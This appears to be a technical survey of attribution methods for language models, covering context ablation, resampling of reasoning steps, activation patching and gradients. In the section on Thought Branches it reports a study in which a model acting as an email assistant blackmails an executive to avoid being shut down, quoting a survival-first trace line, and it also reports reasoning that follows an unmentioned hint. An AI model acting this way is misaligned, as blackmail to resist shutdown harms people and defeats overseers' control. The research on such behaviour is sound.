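| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable and email | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Timetable only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Email only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Leave-one-out gives the timetable and the email a score of 0 each, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.89. The timetable scored 2.89 before the email was added to the prompt. The timetable hasn't changed, and the model may still be using it to produce the time.

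ContextCite handles this case better because some of its random subsets lack both sources. If all four combinations occur equally often and we ignore the LASSO penalty, a source's weight is the average logit with it minus the average logit without it:

$$2.20-\frac{2.20+(-2.94)}{2}=2.57$$

The regression gives each source a weight of 2.57, so neither is missed. The fit is imperfect. It predicts a probability of about 0.97 with both sources and 0.71 with one, but the true probability is 0.90 in both cases.

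Each additional copy of the departure time halves the weight each copy gets, because a copy changes the answer only when all the others are absent. With five copies, each gets about 0.32, and with ten, about 0.01. The chance that even one of 32 random subsets leaves out all ten copies is only about 3%, so the data for the regression would usually contain no evidence that they matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping some subsets out of the regression and checking how well the weights predict the results for those subsets.

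SHAP instead divides the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change a source makes when the sources are added in random order. In the ferry prompt, whichever of the two sources is added first gets 2.89 and the other gets 0, so each averages about 1.45. The scores add up to the joint effect, but each source's score shrinks as more copies are added.

Embedding similarity can help here because encoders are good at finding near-copies. An investigator can group sources that closely resemble each other, read them to check that they state the same fact, and remove each group together. In the ferry prompt, removing the timetable and email together gives them a joint score of 2.89. The search for copies should cover the whole prompt, because testing paragraphs first, as *AttriBoT* does, could otherwise discard both copies if they are in different paragraphs.

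### RISE

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, are more worried about the opposite error of giving a source extra credit because the context repeats it. In their example, a visitor asks three people the way to a café. The first two say to turn left, and the third says to turn right. They argue that if the visitor turns left, most of the credit should go to the first person and almost none to the other two.

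Their method, RISE, scores each source by the information it provides about the output that the rest of the context does not:

$$\text{RISE}(s_i)=\frac{I(s_i;T\mid C\setminus s_i)}{\sum_j I(s_j;T\mid C\setminus s_j)}$$

Here $T$ is the output, or the model's prediction of its next token, and $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning $s_i$ improves predictions of $T$ when the rest of the context is already known, on average over many prompts or generation steps. RISE can estimate this from stored vectors without rerunning the model for each source.

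However, the formula does not give the intended result for the café. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact copies both score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known, so the first person would get no more credit than the second. In the ferry prompt, RISE would give both the timetable and the email zero, as leave-one-out does. The proof also conflicts with their claim that adding a redundant source leaves existing scores unchanged, because copying the timetable would lower its score from positive to zero.

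Their experimental results are also mixed. In a test with GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out scored the same on both measures. Another test measured how much repeated or paraphrased context distorted the scores. RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for removal and 0.29 for attention, where lower is better.

The RISE paper does identify a real problem with removing parts of a prompt indiscriminately. In one of its prompts, removal gave 92% of the credit to the question, because the model can't answer a question it hasn't seen. RISE gave the question almost none and divided the credit among the instructions and the three context passages. ContextCite avoids the problem more simply by always leaving the question in place. A RISE score near zero is still useful for shortening a prompt, since it marks a source that is probably unnecessary. But removing every source with such a score could remove both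 copies of the departure time.

### Other causes of misleading scores

Removal can also miss an indirect effect. Suppose a document gives a person's year of birth, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite might find no source for the second sentence. ContextCite holds the earlier part of the response fixed, so the model can still work out the age from "He was born in 1990" after the document is removed. Scoring the first sentence separately would identify the document as the source of the birth year.

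If the reasoning trace is left in place when a document is removed, it can hide the document's effect in the same way. Measuring the total effect therefore requires the model to generate a new trace without the document.

A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training. Given a long article, Llama-3-8B answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, and the highest ContextCite score for any sentence in it was 0.04. In a summary of a news story about a betting firm, the top sentence scored 34.3. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered. Deleting the whole article would help decide between these explanations. If the answer remained just as probable, the model would not need the article. If the probability fell sharply, repetition would be the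 more likely explanation.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If the model's answer about who visits San Francisco then changes, the deleted sentence is scored as influential because its removal created a false statement. Writers often replace names with pronouns, so a surprising score is a reason to check the shortened text for this problem. Two remedies are deleting larger units and putting a neutral placeholder where the sentence was.

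All probability-based methods need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Without them, an investigator has to have the model answer again and compare the texts.

### Scoring citations and influence separately

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that gives a model ten retrieved documents and asks for an answer with citations. It then measures whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the documents that people marked as evidence, and whether removing each document changes the output. It makes sense to keep the last two measures separate, because one concerns whether the documents support the answer and the other whether the output depends on them.

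On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 53.5% correctly and had an average citation score of 71.6%. Because the citation score gives partial credit and the answer score does not, the 18-point gap does not show that the model cited the right evidence for 18% more of the questions than it answered correctly. A model that cites one of two correct documents and nothing else gets a citation score of 67%, but an answer must closely match the expected wording to get any credit.

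Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence in this large run, because it would have taken about eleven runs of the model per question instead of one. They report it for only one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. In the removal test, one cited document counted as used and the other as having little influence. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential.

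The influence score $\phi$ combines the change in the answer's words with the change in its citations:

$$\phi=0.8\times(\text{change in words})+0.2\times(\text{change in citations})$$

Each change is scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). The cutoff for "influential" is normally the median score of the ten documents, so about half of them will count as influential regardless of what the model does.

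In this example the average score was 0.97. Since no score can exceed 1, even the lowest of the ten must have been about 0.65 or higher. The cited document with "little influence" therefore had a high score that was below the median. Nearly every removal must have changed most of the words in the answer, which may reflect the model's unstable phrasing more than its sources. Checking whether the answer still gave the directors the same nationality would have been more useful. The example illustrates how citations and influence can be measured separately, but it is weak evidence that seven uncited documents contributed to the answer.

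Comparing the answers written with and without a document can also miss real effects. If removing the document lowers the probability of the most likely word from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely word will still write the same answer.

### Shortlisting by similarity and confirming by re-running

Lin and colleagues combine an encoder with repeated runs of the model in a system called BLIP, which looks for a small part of the text that is enough to reproduce the answer. It works as follows:

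1. Divide the text into 20 blocks of equal size and rank them by their similarity to the question and answer together.
2. Give the model the top block and ask the question again. If the answer differs, add the next block, and so on until the answer returns. If about eight blocks are not enough, search the rest of the ranking by repeated halving.
3. Delete sentences from the blocks that remain, keeping each deletion only if the model still gives the same answer. Stop when no single sentence can go.

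A language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. The encoder only sets the order of the search, so a bad ranking slows the process but cannot make it accept a passage that fails to reproduce the answer.

The ranking usually saves a lot of work. On three of the question sets, the top two or three blocks were enough for about three-quarters of the questions. The final passages averaged between 3% and 11% of the text. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole procedure cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took about 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the time to compute embeddings. On the research papers, testing the full text one sentence at a time cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question and took more than two hours.

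BLIP does not stop until it has reproduced the answer, which is how Lin and colleagues define accuracy, so its reported accuracy of 100%, over 30% higher than the best alternative, is to be expected. A better test used questions about large tables of films and restaurants, for which the correct rows were known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions. Similarity alone, even when given the number of rows to return, found exactly the right ones for 32% to 68%. In a small study, eight people rated how well the passages supported the answers, and BLIP averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for similarity.

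These results show that BLIP is good at finding evidence a reader can check, but not that the model originally used that evidence. When BLIP reproduces an answer from a passage, it uses a new prompt containing only that passage and the question. This shows that the passage is sufficient for the model to produce the answer, but the original prompt may have contained other sufficient passages. In the ferry example, the model would answer 21:40 from either the timetable or the email alone. BLIP would return whichever one its search reached first, although the model might originally have relied on the other.

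A passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper was published, for which one passage gave the right year but was a reference to a different paper. Similarly, if the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce it. Yes-or-no questions are particularly risky because an irrelevant passage can easily lead to the same answer by chance. Of the questions about contracts, 71% were of this kind. A model that already knows the answer may not need any passage, so it helps to ask the question with an empty context first.

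The model may also behave differently when it reads a passage alone. When Lin and colleagues added other parts of the text back to a sufficient passage, the answer changed in 6% to 12% of cases on average, depending on the model. Removing the passage from the full text is therefore a useful second test. If the answer disappears, the passage was also necessary in the original prompt. If the answer stays, BLIP can search for other sufficient passages. Looking for up to five raised its cost only from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. If this search finds both the timetable and the email, and the model can't give the departure time with both removed, an investigator can report that the time came from one or both of them.

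## Replacing and resampling reasoning steps

In the ferry example, an investigator can delete the timetable and know what is left, because the model did not write the other passages. Steps in a reasoning trace are harder to test because the model wrote each one with all the earlier ones in its context, so a later step may repeat what the investigator deletes. If the investigator has the model regenerate the later steps, it may also regenerate the deleted one.

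Both problems arise in the pen trace, where the third step is "4 × 3 = 12", the fifth is "20 − 12 = 8" and the answer is 8 dollars. The table gives the likely result of each of four tests of the third step.

| Change to "4 × 3 = 12" | Later steps | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Kept | 8 dollars | "20 − 12 = 8" still contains the 12 and the result |
| Delete it | Rewritten | 8 dollars | The model multiplies 4 by 3 again |
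| Change it to "4 × 3 = 13" | Kept | 8 dollars | The model copies the 8 from the fifth step |
| Change it to "4 × 3 = 13" | Rewritten | 7 dollars, or 8 if the model notices the error | The new subtraction uses the 13 |

Only the last test is likely to show that the answer depends on the multiplication. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test on ten questions. They corrupted a step, had the model rewrite the rest, and gave the step a high score if this repeatedly made a correct solution fail. After they pruned the dispensable steps, the average score of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88, so the model didn't need much of the original traces.

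*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a variant that shifts the numbers in a step by small random amounts and then has the model answer immediately. The test is run with the earlier steps intact and again with their numbers shifted too. The second version helps with redundancy because the model can no longer get the correct number from an earlier step, but it can still get any number that also appears in the question, which is left unchanged.

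Long reasoning traces often contain redundant steps. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of steps from which a model could still answer a mathematics problem correctly at least four times out of five. They first cut any step that gave the answer away and everything after the point where the earlier steps were already enough. Across five models and two sets of problems, their best method kept an average of 18% to 31% of what was left. Removing steps in random order did almost as well, which suggests that many different small sets are enough. A step's absence from one such set is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

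### Resampling in *Thought Anchors*

A model would rarely write "4 × 3 = 13" itself, and it may treat a planted error differently from its own steps. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model write the replacement. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations starting just before it, in which the model wrote another sentence $T_i$ in its place, and 100 starting just after it. They chose problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, so that a sentence could make a correct answer more or less likely.

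They then compared the two sets of final answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations from before the sentence that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share from after it, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that 40% of the continuations that start before a sentence end in the answer 19 and 60% end in 20, while 80% of those that start after it end in 19 and 20% end in 20. The divergence is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)=0.38$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it measures how much a sentence changed the answers but not whether it moved them toward the right one.

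The replacement is often the original sentence in other words. Comparing two versions of the same step would make almost any step look unimportant, so Bogdan and colleagues keep only the continuations in which an encoder rates $T_i$ as dissimilar to $S_i$, written $T_i\not\approx S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the model replaces the sentence and $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when it stays.

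In the full trace for the problem about binary digits, the model first settles on 20 bits. Sentence 13 then proposes converting the number to decimal and using that to work out the number of bits. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls between sentences 6 and 12 and jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest importance in the trace. A simpler test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, misses the jump because the model has not done the conversion yet. The model computes 19 in sentence 41 but doesn't attribute the missing bit to the leading zero until sentence 66. The 19 therefore cannot have come from that explanation originally, although a reader looking for the best support for the answer might pick it.

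Across all 20 traces, sentences that plan, express doubt or change course had the most effect on the answer. Sentences that recall facts or calculate had less, and those that state the final answer had the least. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed much the same pattern on the same problems.

The low effect of sentences that state the answer is a problem for ranking steps by similarity, because these sentences will usually match the answer most closely. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this low effect. It measured the probability of the answer after each reasoning step in several model families. The probability typically jumped to a stable high value well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step, and later steps left it unchanged. A model may restate its answer many times after that point, and every restatement would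 get a high similarity score.

The same continuations can be used to measure how one sentence influences a later one. A program searches each continuation for the sentence most similar to the later one and counts a match if the cosine is at least 0.8. The influence of the earlier sentence is the match rate with it minus the match rate without it. In a problem about the page numbers of a book, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" added 0.32 to the chance that the model would later go through each step again. A sentence adding up the 4's lowered the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. A similarity score can't show that one step makes another less likely.

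### Attention in *Thought Anchors*

Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights for each pair of sentences, then measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. Those sentences mostly involved planning, doubt or checking, while calculations received little attention.

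The attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. The correlation is weak, but it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. A sentence's position also affects the scores, because a late sentence shares attention with more sentences but is closer to the ones that follow it.

To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads, and to 37% when they disabled mostly other heads in the same layers. When they disabled only 256 heads, accuracy fell to 49% and 53%, respectively. Receiver heads therefore probably contribute more than others, but the researchers had to disable more than a quarter of the model's heads to show this.

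To test cause directly, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed in each later sentence. In the trace about binary digits, this linked the decision to recheck 20 bits (sentence 12) to the observation that the new result was 19 (sentence 43), and that observation to the question of why the two differed (sentence 65). The results agreed weakly with resampling overall, but better for sentences fewer than five apart (a rank correlation of 0.34), where indirect effects probably play a smaller part. Blocking attention also creates conditions absent from the model's training, which could distort the results.

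*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises another objection, that blocking attention in this way measures how the whole distribution of possible tokens changes at a sentence's position rather than the effect on the sentence actually written there. Its own method, AttriCoT, measures the effect on the written sentence and can also use tests that remove several steps at once, which should help when two steps contain the same information.

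### Similar steps with different effects

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found two steps in a geometry solution that look almost interchangeable. One is "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." The other is "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer. The second raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error in the position of one point. An encoder would probably place the two steps close together and rate them about equally similar to the answer.

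Du and colleagues measure a step's importance as the probability of reaching the answer after the step minus the probability before it. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this difference shows the direction of the effect. They also tested whether language models could identify the important steps by reading. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements.

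Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a step was removable, on data where chance accuracy was 50%. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations were at least 80% accurate. Those that used only a sentence embedding from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did worse, though generally better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the steps and was at most 60% accurate. So an embedding contains some information about a step's importance, but extracting it took a trained classifier, and the embedding's cosine similarity to the answer may not capture it. Hiding the earlier steps from the activation-based classifier lowered its accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that any method that encodes each step alone loses some information about its importance.

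### Keeping a step's content out of the whole trace

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its content, since the model can return to the idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario with a model acting as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmails him. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

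Their basic importance formula is the one from *Thought Anchors*, with a different encoder. They also measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many rounds of resampling its content survives:

1. Have the model write the trace again from the sentence's position.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count and resample from the new sentence's position.
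4. Otherwise, stop.

A second measure, importance++, uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears from its position onward:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and an importance++ of only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though they look like an obvious motive for blackmail. Planning sentences had more effect. The basic formula, which is less strict than importance++, had shown little difference between types of sentence.

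The result for planning sentences needs some caution, because importance++ can make a step shortly before the decision look more decisive than it was. A continuation with no sentence resembling "threaten to expose the affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever led the model away from the idea, so selecting such continuations partly selects the outcome. This problem affects the self-preservation finding less, since a model can blackmail someone without writing about its survival. Macar and colleagues still don't treat that finding as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a model's internal states may differ from what it writes.

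They also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences the model itself produced at that point changed the rate much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. This suggests that an edit with no effect may have failed because it didn't fit the trace. In mathematics, by contrast, 9% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the surrounding reasoning, compared with 32% of the model's own sentences. Planting a wrong number in the pen trace may therefore be a fairer test than planting a motive in the blackmail trace.

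Another experiment, by Macar and colleagues, tested how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They told a model that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, then selected reasoning traces that gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They copied increasingly long parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, so the answer usually can't be attributed to a single step.

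### What an encoder error does to these tests

*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* measure causal effects by rerunning the model, but they use cosine similarity to decide which of the new runs count. (Levy and colleagues used a language model for a similar judgment.) An encoder is better suited to this task than to finding an answer's origin, since it only has to tell whether two sentences have the same meaning. It can still make mistakes, which affect the causal result.

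Two of the replacements for sentence 13 in the trace about binary digits show how the filter could fail. "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" is the same plan as the original in other words, and it led to the correct answer. The other replacement proposes "converting the first few digits to binary", a different plan in similar wording, and it led to a wrong answer. The filter should drop the first and keep the second, but an encoder that responds mainly to vocabulary could easily keep both or drop both.

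Suppose the original sentence leads to the correct answer 80% of the time. Of 100 replacements, 40 restate it and lead to the correct answer 80% of the time, while 60 differ in meaning and do so 30% of the time. If the encoder identifies every restatement, the original is compared only with the 60 different sentences, and its measured effect on accuracy is 50 percentage points. If the encoder mistakes 20 of the restatements for different sentences, the comparison group succeeds 42.5% of the time and the measured effect shrinks to 37.5 points.

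The encoder can also distort the result by making the opposite mistake and dropping sentences that do differ from the original. Suppose it drops 20 of these because they share words with the original, and those 20 succeed only 10% of the time. The remaining 40 succeed 40% of the time, so the measured effect is 40 points, which is too small. If the dropped sentences had been unusually successful, the measured effect would have been too large.

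Calculations are particularly at risk because many encoders barely distinguish one number from another. If the model replaced "4 × 3 = 12" with "4 × 3 = 13", the encoder might treat the two as the same, and the filter would drop a run in which the step made a difference. This may partly explain why calculations ranked low in *Thought Anchors*. Du and colleagues, who did not filter by similarity, found that calculations were among the steps most likely to matter in correct solutions by a small Qwen reasoning model. But they also used different problems and longer steps, so the filter may not explain the difference. Planning also ranked above calculation in the attention results, which involve no encoder.

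The threshold is another problem because both studies set it at the median similarity. If a model nearly always restated its steps, the filter would still treat many restatements as new ideas. Even a sensible threshold can leave too little data, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that importance is unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter.

Errors accumulate in importance++ because the encoder checks every later sentence for the original idea. If it falsely matches 1% of unrelated sentences, and these errors are independent, a 100-sentence continuation without the original idea has only a 37% chance of passing. Shorter continuations are more likely to pass, so they will be overrepresented. If the encoder instead misses a paraphrase, the idea stays in the comparison group and its effect looks too small. Anyone relying on these measures should read some pairs near the threshold,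 repeat the analysis with a second encoder and report how many continuations passed.

### Changing the model's internal values

Text edits and resampling both change what the model reads. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) instead changed the model's internal representation of a step and left the text unchanged. They used patching, which copies some of a layer's token vectors from one run into another.

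The test problems use invented names so that the model can't answer from memory. For example, a prompt might state that Dovin's mentor is Grelk, that Grelk's town is Pasmo, and that Tarvin's town is Oskel. When asked for the town of Dovin's mentor, the model writes "Step 1: Grelk" and then answers "Pasmo". In a second run, the prompt gives Dovin's mentor as Tarvin. If copying the vectors for "Tarvin" from the second run over those for "Grelk" in the first changes the first run's answer to "Oskel", the answer depends on what the step represents. Copying the vectors could also change the answer by disrupting the model in a general way, but that would be unlikely to produce "Oskel" specifically. Embedding similarity would be of little use here, because "Grelk" and "Pasmo" have nothing in common as text.

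In Qwen3-4B, patching a step at layer 8, the study's main layer, produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 tests, compared with 8.9% to 12.5% for patching at random positions. When the researchers instead edited the written name and had the model continue, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Among the tests they could match, 111 succeeded only with the text edit and 14 only with the patch.

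Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. They argue that when the text changes, the model may reread a transcript that is no longer consistent and adjust. But part of the gap between the two methods may come from the limits of patching. A text edit changes the input to every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the longer one. Even patching the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, less often than the text edit did.

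The text edit directly tests whether the answer would have been different if the step had contained different words, and for that question 88.2% is not an overstatement. The patch is more informative about how the content of a step reaches the answer.

The gap was 20.2 percentage points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on those with six, so the tests agreed least on the easiest problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its steps. Patching worked in 68.4% of its tests with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. All of these problems involve looking up names, so the percentages may not apply to mathematics or ordinary questions.

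Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model's weights instead. To test the third step of the pen trace, they would give the model the question and the first two steps and ask for an immediate answer. They would then train a copy of the model to be less likely to write "4 × 3 = 12" at that point, and measure how the probability of the same answer changes. If $h_n$ is everything before step $n$, $a_n$ is the immediate answer and $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, the step's credit is

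$$c_n=\big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{\text{retrained}}(a_n\mid h_n)\,\big|$$

No later steps are present that could preserve or regenerate the deleted content. In 50 correct traces, removing the steps with the lowest credit generally preserved accuracy better than removing the steps scored lowest by two other methods, one of which used attention. Retraining might also damage the model in general, but accuracy on unrelated questions was similar whether the target step had high or low credit.

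This method requires a separate round of training for every step, and the written step is never in the context when the model answers. It measures whether the computation behind a step supports the answer, which is useful for shortening traces, but it does not show whether the model later used the written step.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in five models whether similarity between internal representations, rather than between texts, is a good guide to cause. Each model answered a question both directly and after reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features, to see which features were active each time. They measured the overlap with a cosine and two other scores, then removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded how much the answer's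 probability fell.

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability far more than removing random other features. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, only about 8% more often than the base rate. The correlation was stronger in the late layers of most models and sometimes negative in early ones. The experiment compares two ways of answering a question rather than a reasoning step with an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about tracing. Still, it suggests that cosine similarity isn't a test of cause even when it is computed inside the model.

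### First steps that resemble the conclusion

Liao and colleagues found that the first step of a trace is the most similar to its conclusion. They tested the first step's influence by starting traces with an edited conclusion. Their other experiments used real first steps and are better evidence of whether steps more similar to the conclusion also influence it more.

In one test, researchers stopped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after its first reasoning step and had it answer. When the early answer was wrong, the final answer was correct about 40 percentage points less often than when the early answer was right. The early and final results had a correlation of 0.60. This fits the idea that the first step matters, but a hard question also makes both answers more likely to be wrong. Grouping the questions by difficulty still left gaps of 33 to 43 points, so difficulty probably doesn't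 fully explain the difference.

The model may also favor an answer before it writes anything. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode and found that in 61% of traces, the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onward. In such cases, the first step and the conclusion can agree because the model was already likely to reach that conclusion, and replacing the step might not change it.

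Liao and colleagues came closest to a direct test with *LaBoR*, a set of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept only flawed steps from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one had recovered. When eight models had to continue from these steps, their accuracy was 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower in most cases than when they saw only the question, though Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected.

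These drops are much smaller than the 66 and 34 points in the edited-conclusion experiment, but they may understate the influence of a first step. The best model solved only 47.2% of the problems, which limited how far accuracy could fall. Most of the models were also continuing another model's text, which may influence them less than their own would. The interventions therefore support a modest version of the claim, that a bad start often lowers accuracy, but they don't show whether the first step has the most influence.

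## Attribution from gradients and attention

Anyone with access to a model's internals can use gradients or attention weights to look for an answer's sources. Both methods usually take less computation than removing sources one at a time, but neither directly measures the effect of removing one.

### What a gradient measures

A model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's input vector. Let $x$ stand for all the input vectors and $F(x)=\log p(R\mid x)$ for the log-probability of the response $R$. The gradient $g_j=\partial F/\partial x_j$ contains, for each number in token $j$'s vector, the rate at which $F$ changes as that number changes. If one of these rates is 0.5, raising the corresponding number by 0.01 raises the log-probability by about 0.005. One backward pass computes these rates for every token.

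The simplest way to turn these rates into a score for a source $s$ is the gradient norm, which adds up their sizes:

$$\text{norm}(s)=\sum_{j\in s}\lVert g_j\rVert_1$$

The norm has no sign, so a source that made the response less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each rate by the distance between the actual vector $x_j$ and a baseline $x'_j$, which is often all zeros:

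$$\text{GxI}(s)=\sum_{j\in s}(x_j-x'_j)\cdot g_j$$

This estimates how much $F$ would fall if the source's vectors moved all the way to the baseline, assuming that the rates stayed constant along the way. They rarely do. Integrated gradients therefore averages the rates along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}(s)=\sum_{j\in s}(x_j-x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

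A program approximates the integral in several steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) credit Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) with gradient times input and Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) with integrated gradients.

### How a saturated output hides a source

Take the first version of the ferry prompt, in which only the timetable gives the departure time. Removing it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.05, a fall of 2.89 in log-probability. Now suppose we could fade the timetable in gradually, from absent ($t=0$) to fully present ($t=1$), and that the log-probability followed this invented curve:

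$$F(t)=-0.105-2.89\,(1-t)^2$$

| Strength of the timetable, $t$ | Probability of the answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 4.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

When the timetable is fully present, the output is saturated, so a little more or less of the timetable makes no difference. The gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are also 0, even though the answer depends heavily on the timetable. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path. This average is 2.89, the same as the effect of removing the timetable.

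Duplicated facts can also saturate an output. Add the hotel's email, which gives the same time, and let $e$ be its strength:

$$F(t,e)=-0.105-2.89\,(1-t)^2(1-e)^2$$

Either source alone is enough for a probability of 0.90. Plain gradients give both sources a score of 0, as leave-one-out does. If both sources are scaled up from the baseline together, integrated gradients gives each a score of 1.45, the same as SHAP. Its scores add up to the total change in $F$, a property called completeness.

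Completeness doesn't make the individual scores reliable. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients, can in some cases do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. The path is also artificial, because no one could write a half-faded timetable and the model was never trained on anything like it.

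### How well gradients predict the effect of removal

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with actual removals in two reasoning models. The models had to judge whether the author of a story was in the wrong, and in some prompts the user suggested that the author was. The researchers trained a small network to edit a model's internal vectors, token by token, so that the model would respond as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They scored each edit with integrated gradients, then switched off some edits one at a time and measured the effect.

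The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for the Gemma model and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. Edit size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information. However, each correlation was computed from only ten edits, including the five with the highest scores, and a sample with extreme scores tends to produce a higher correlation than a random one. The edits were also artificial, so the scores are only indirect evidence about passages in a prompt.

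Many of the highest scores fell on whitespace and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5% of tokens in their sequence. Im and colleagues then copied the original model's vectors at such positions, and at the question, from one version of the prompt to the other. This transferred a substantial part of the suggestion's influence and sometimes changed the final answer. Similarity scores could not have shown that influence passed through these tokens, because an indent has no meaning for an encoder to match.

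Integrated gradients usually does better than gradient times input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens they ranked highly, and integrated gradients did better on factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment. All the established methods did much worse on sentiment, where the evidence is spread over many words.

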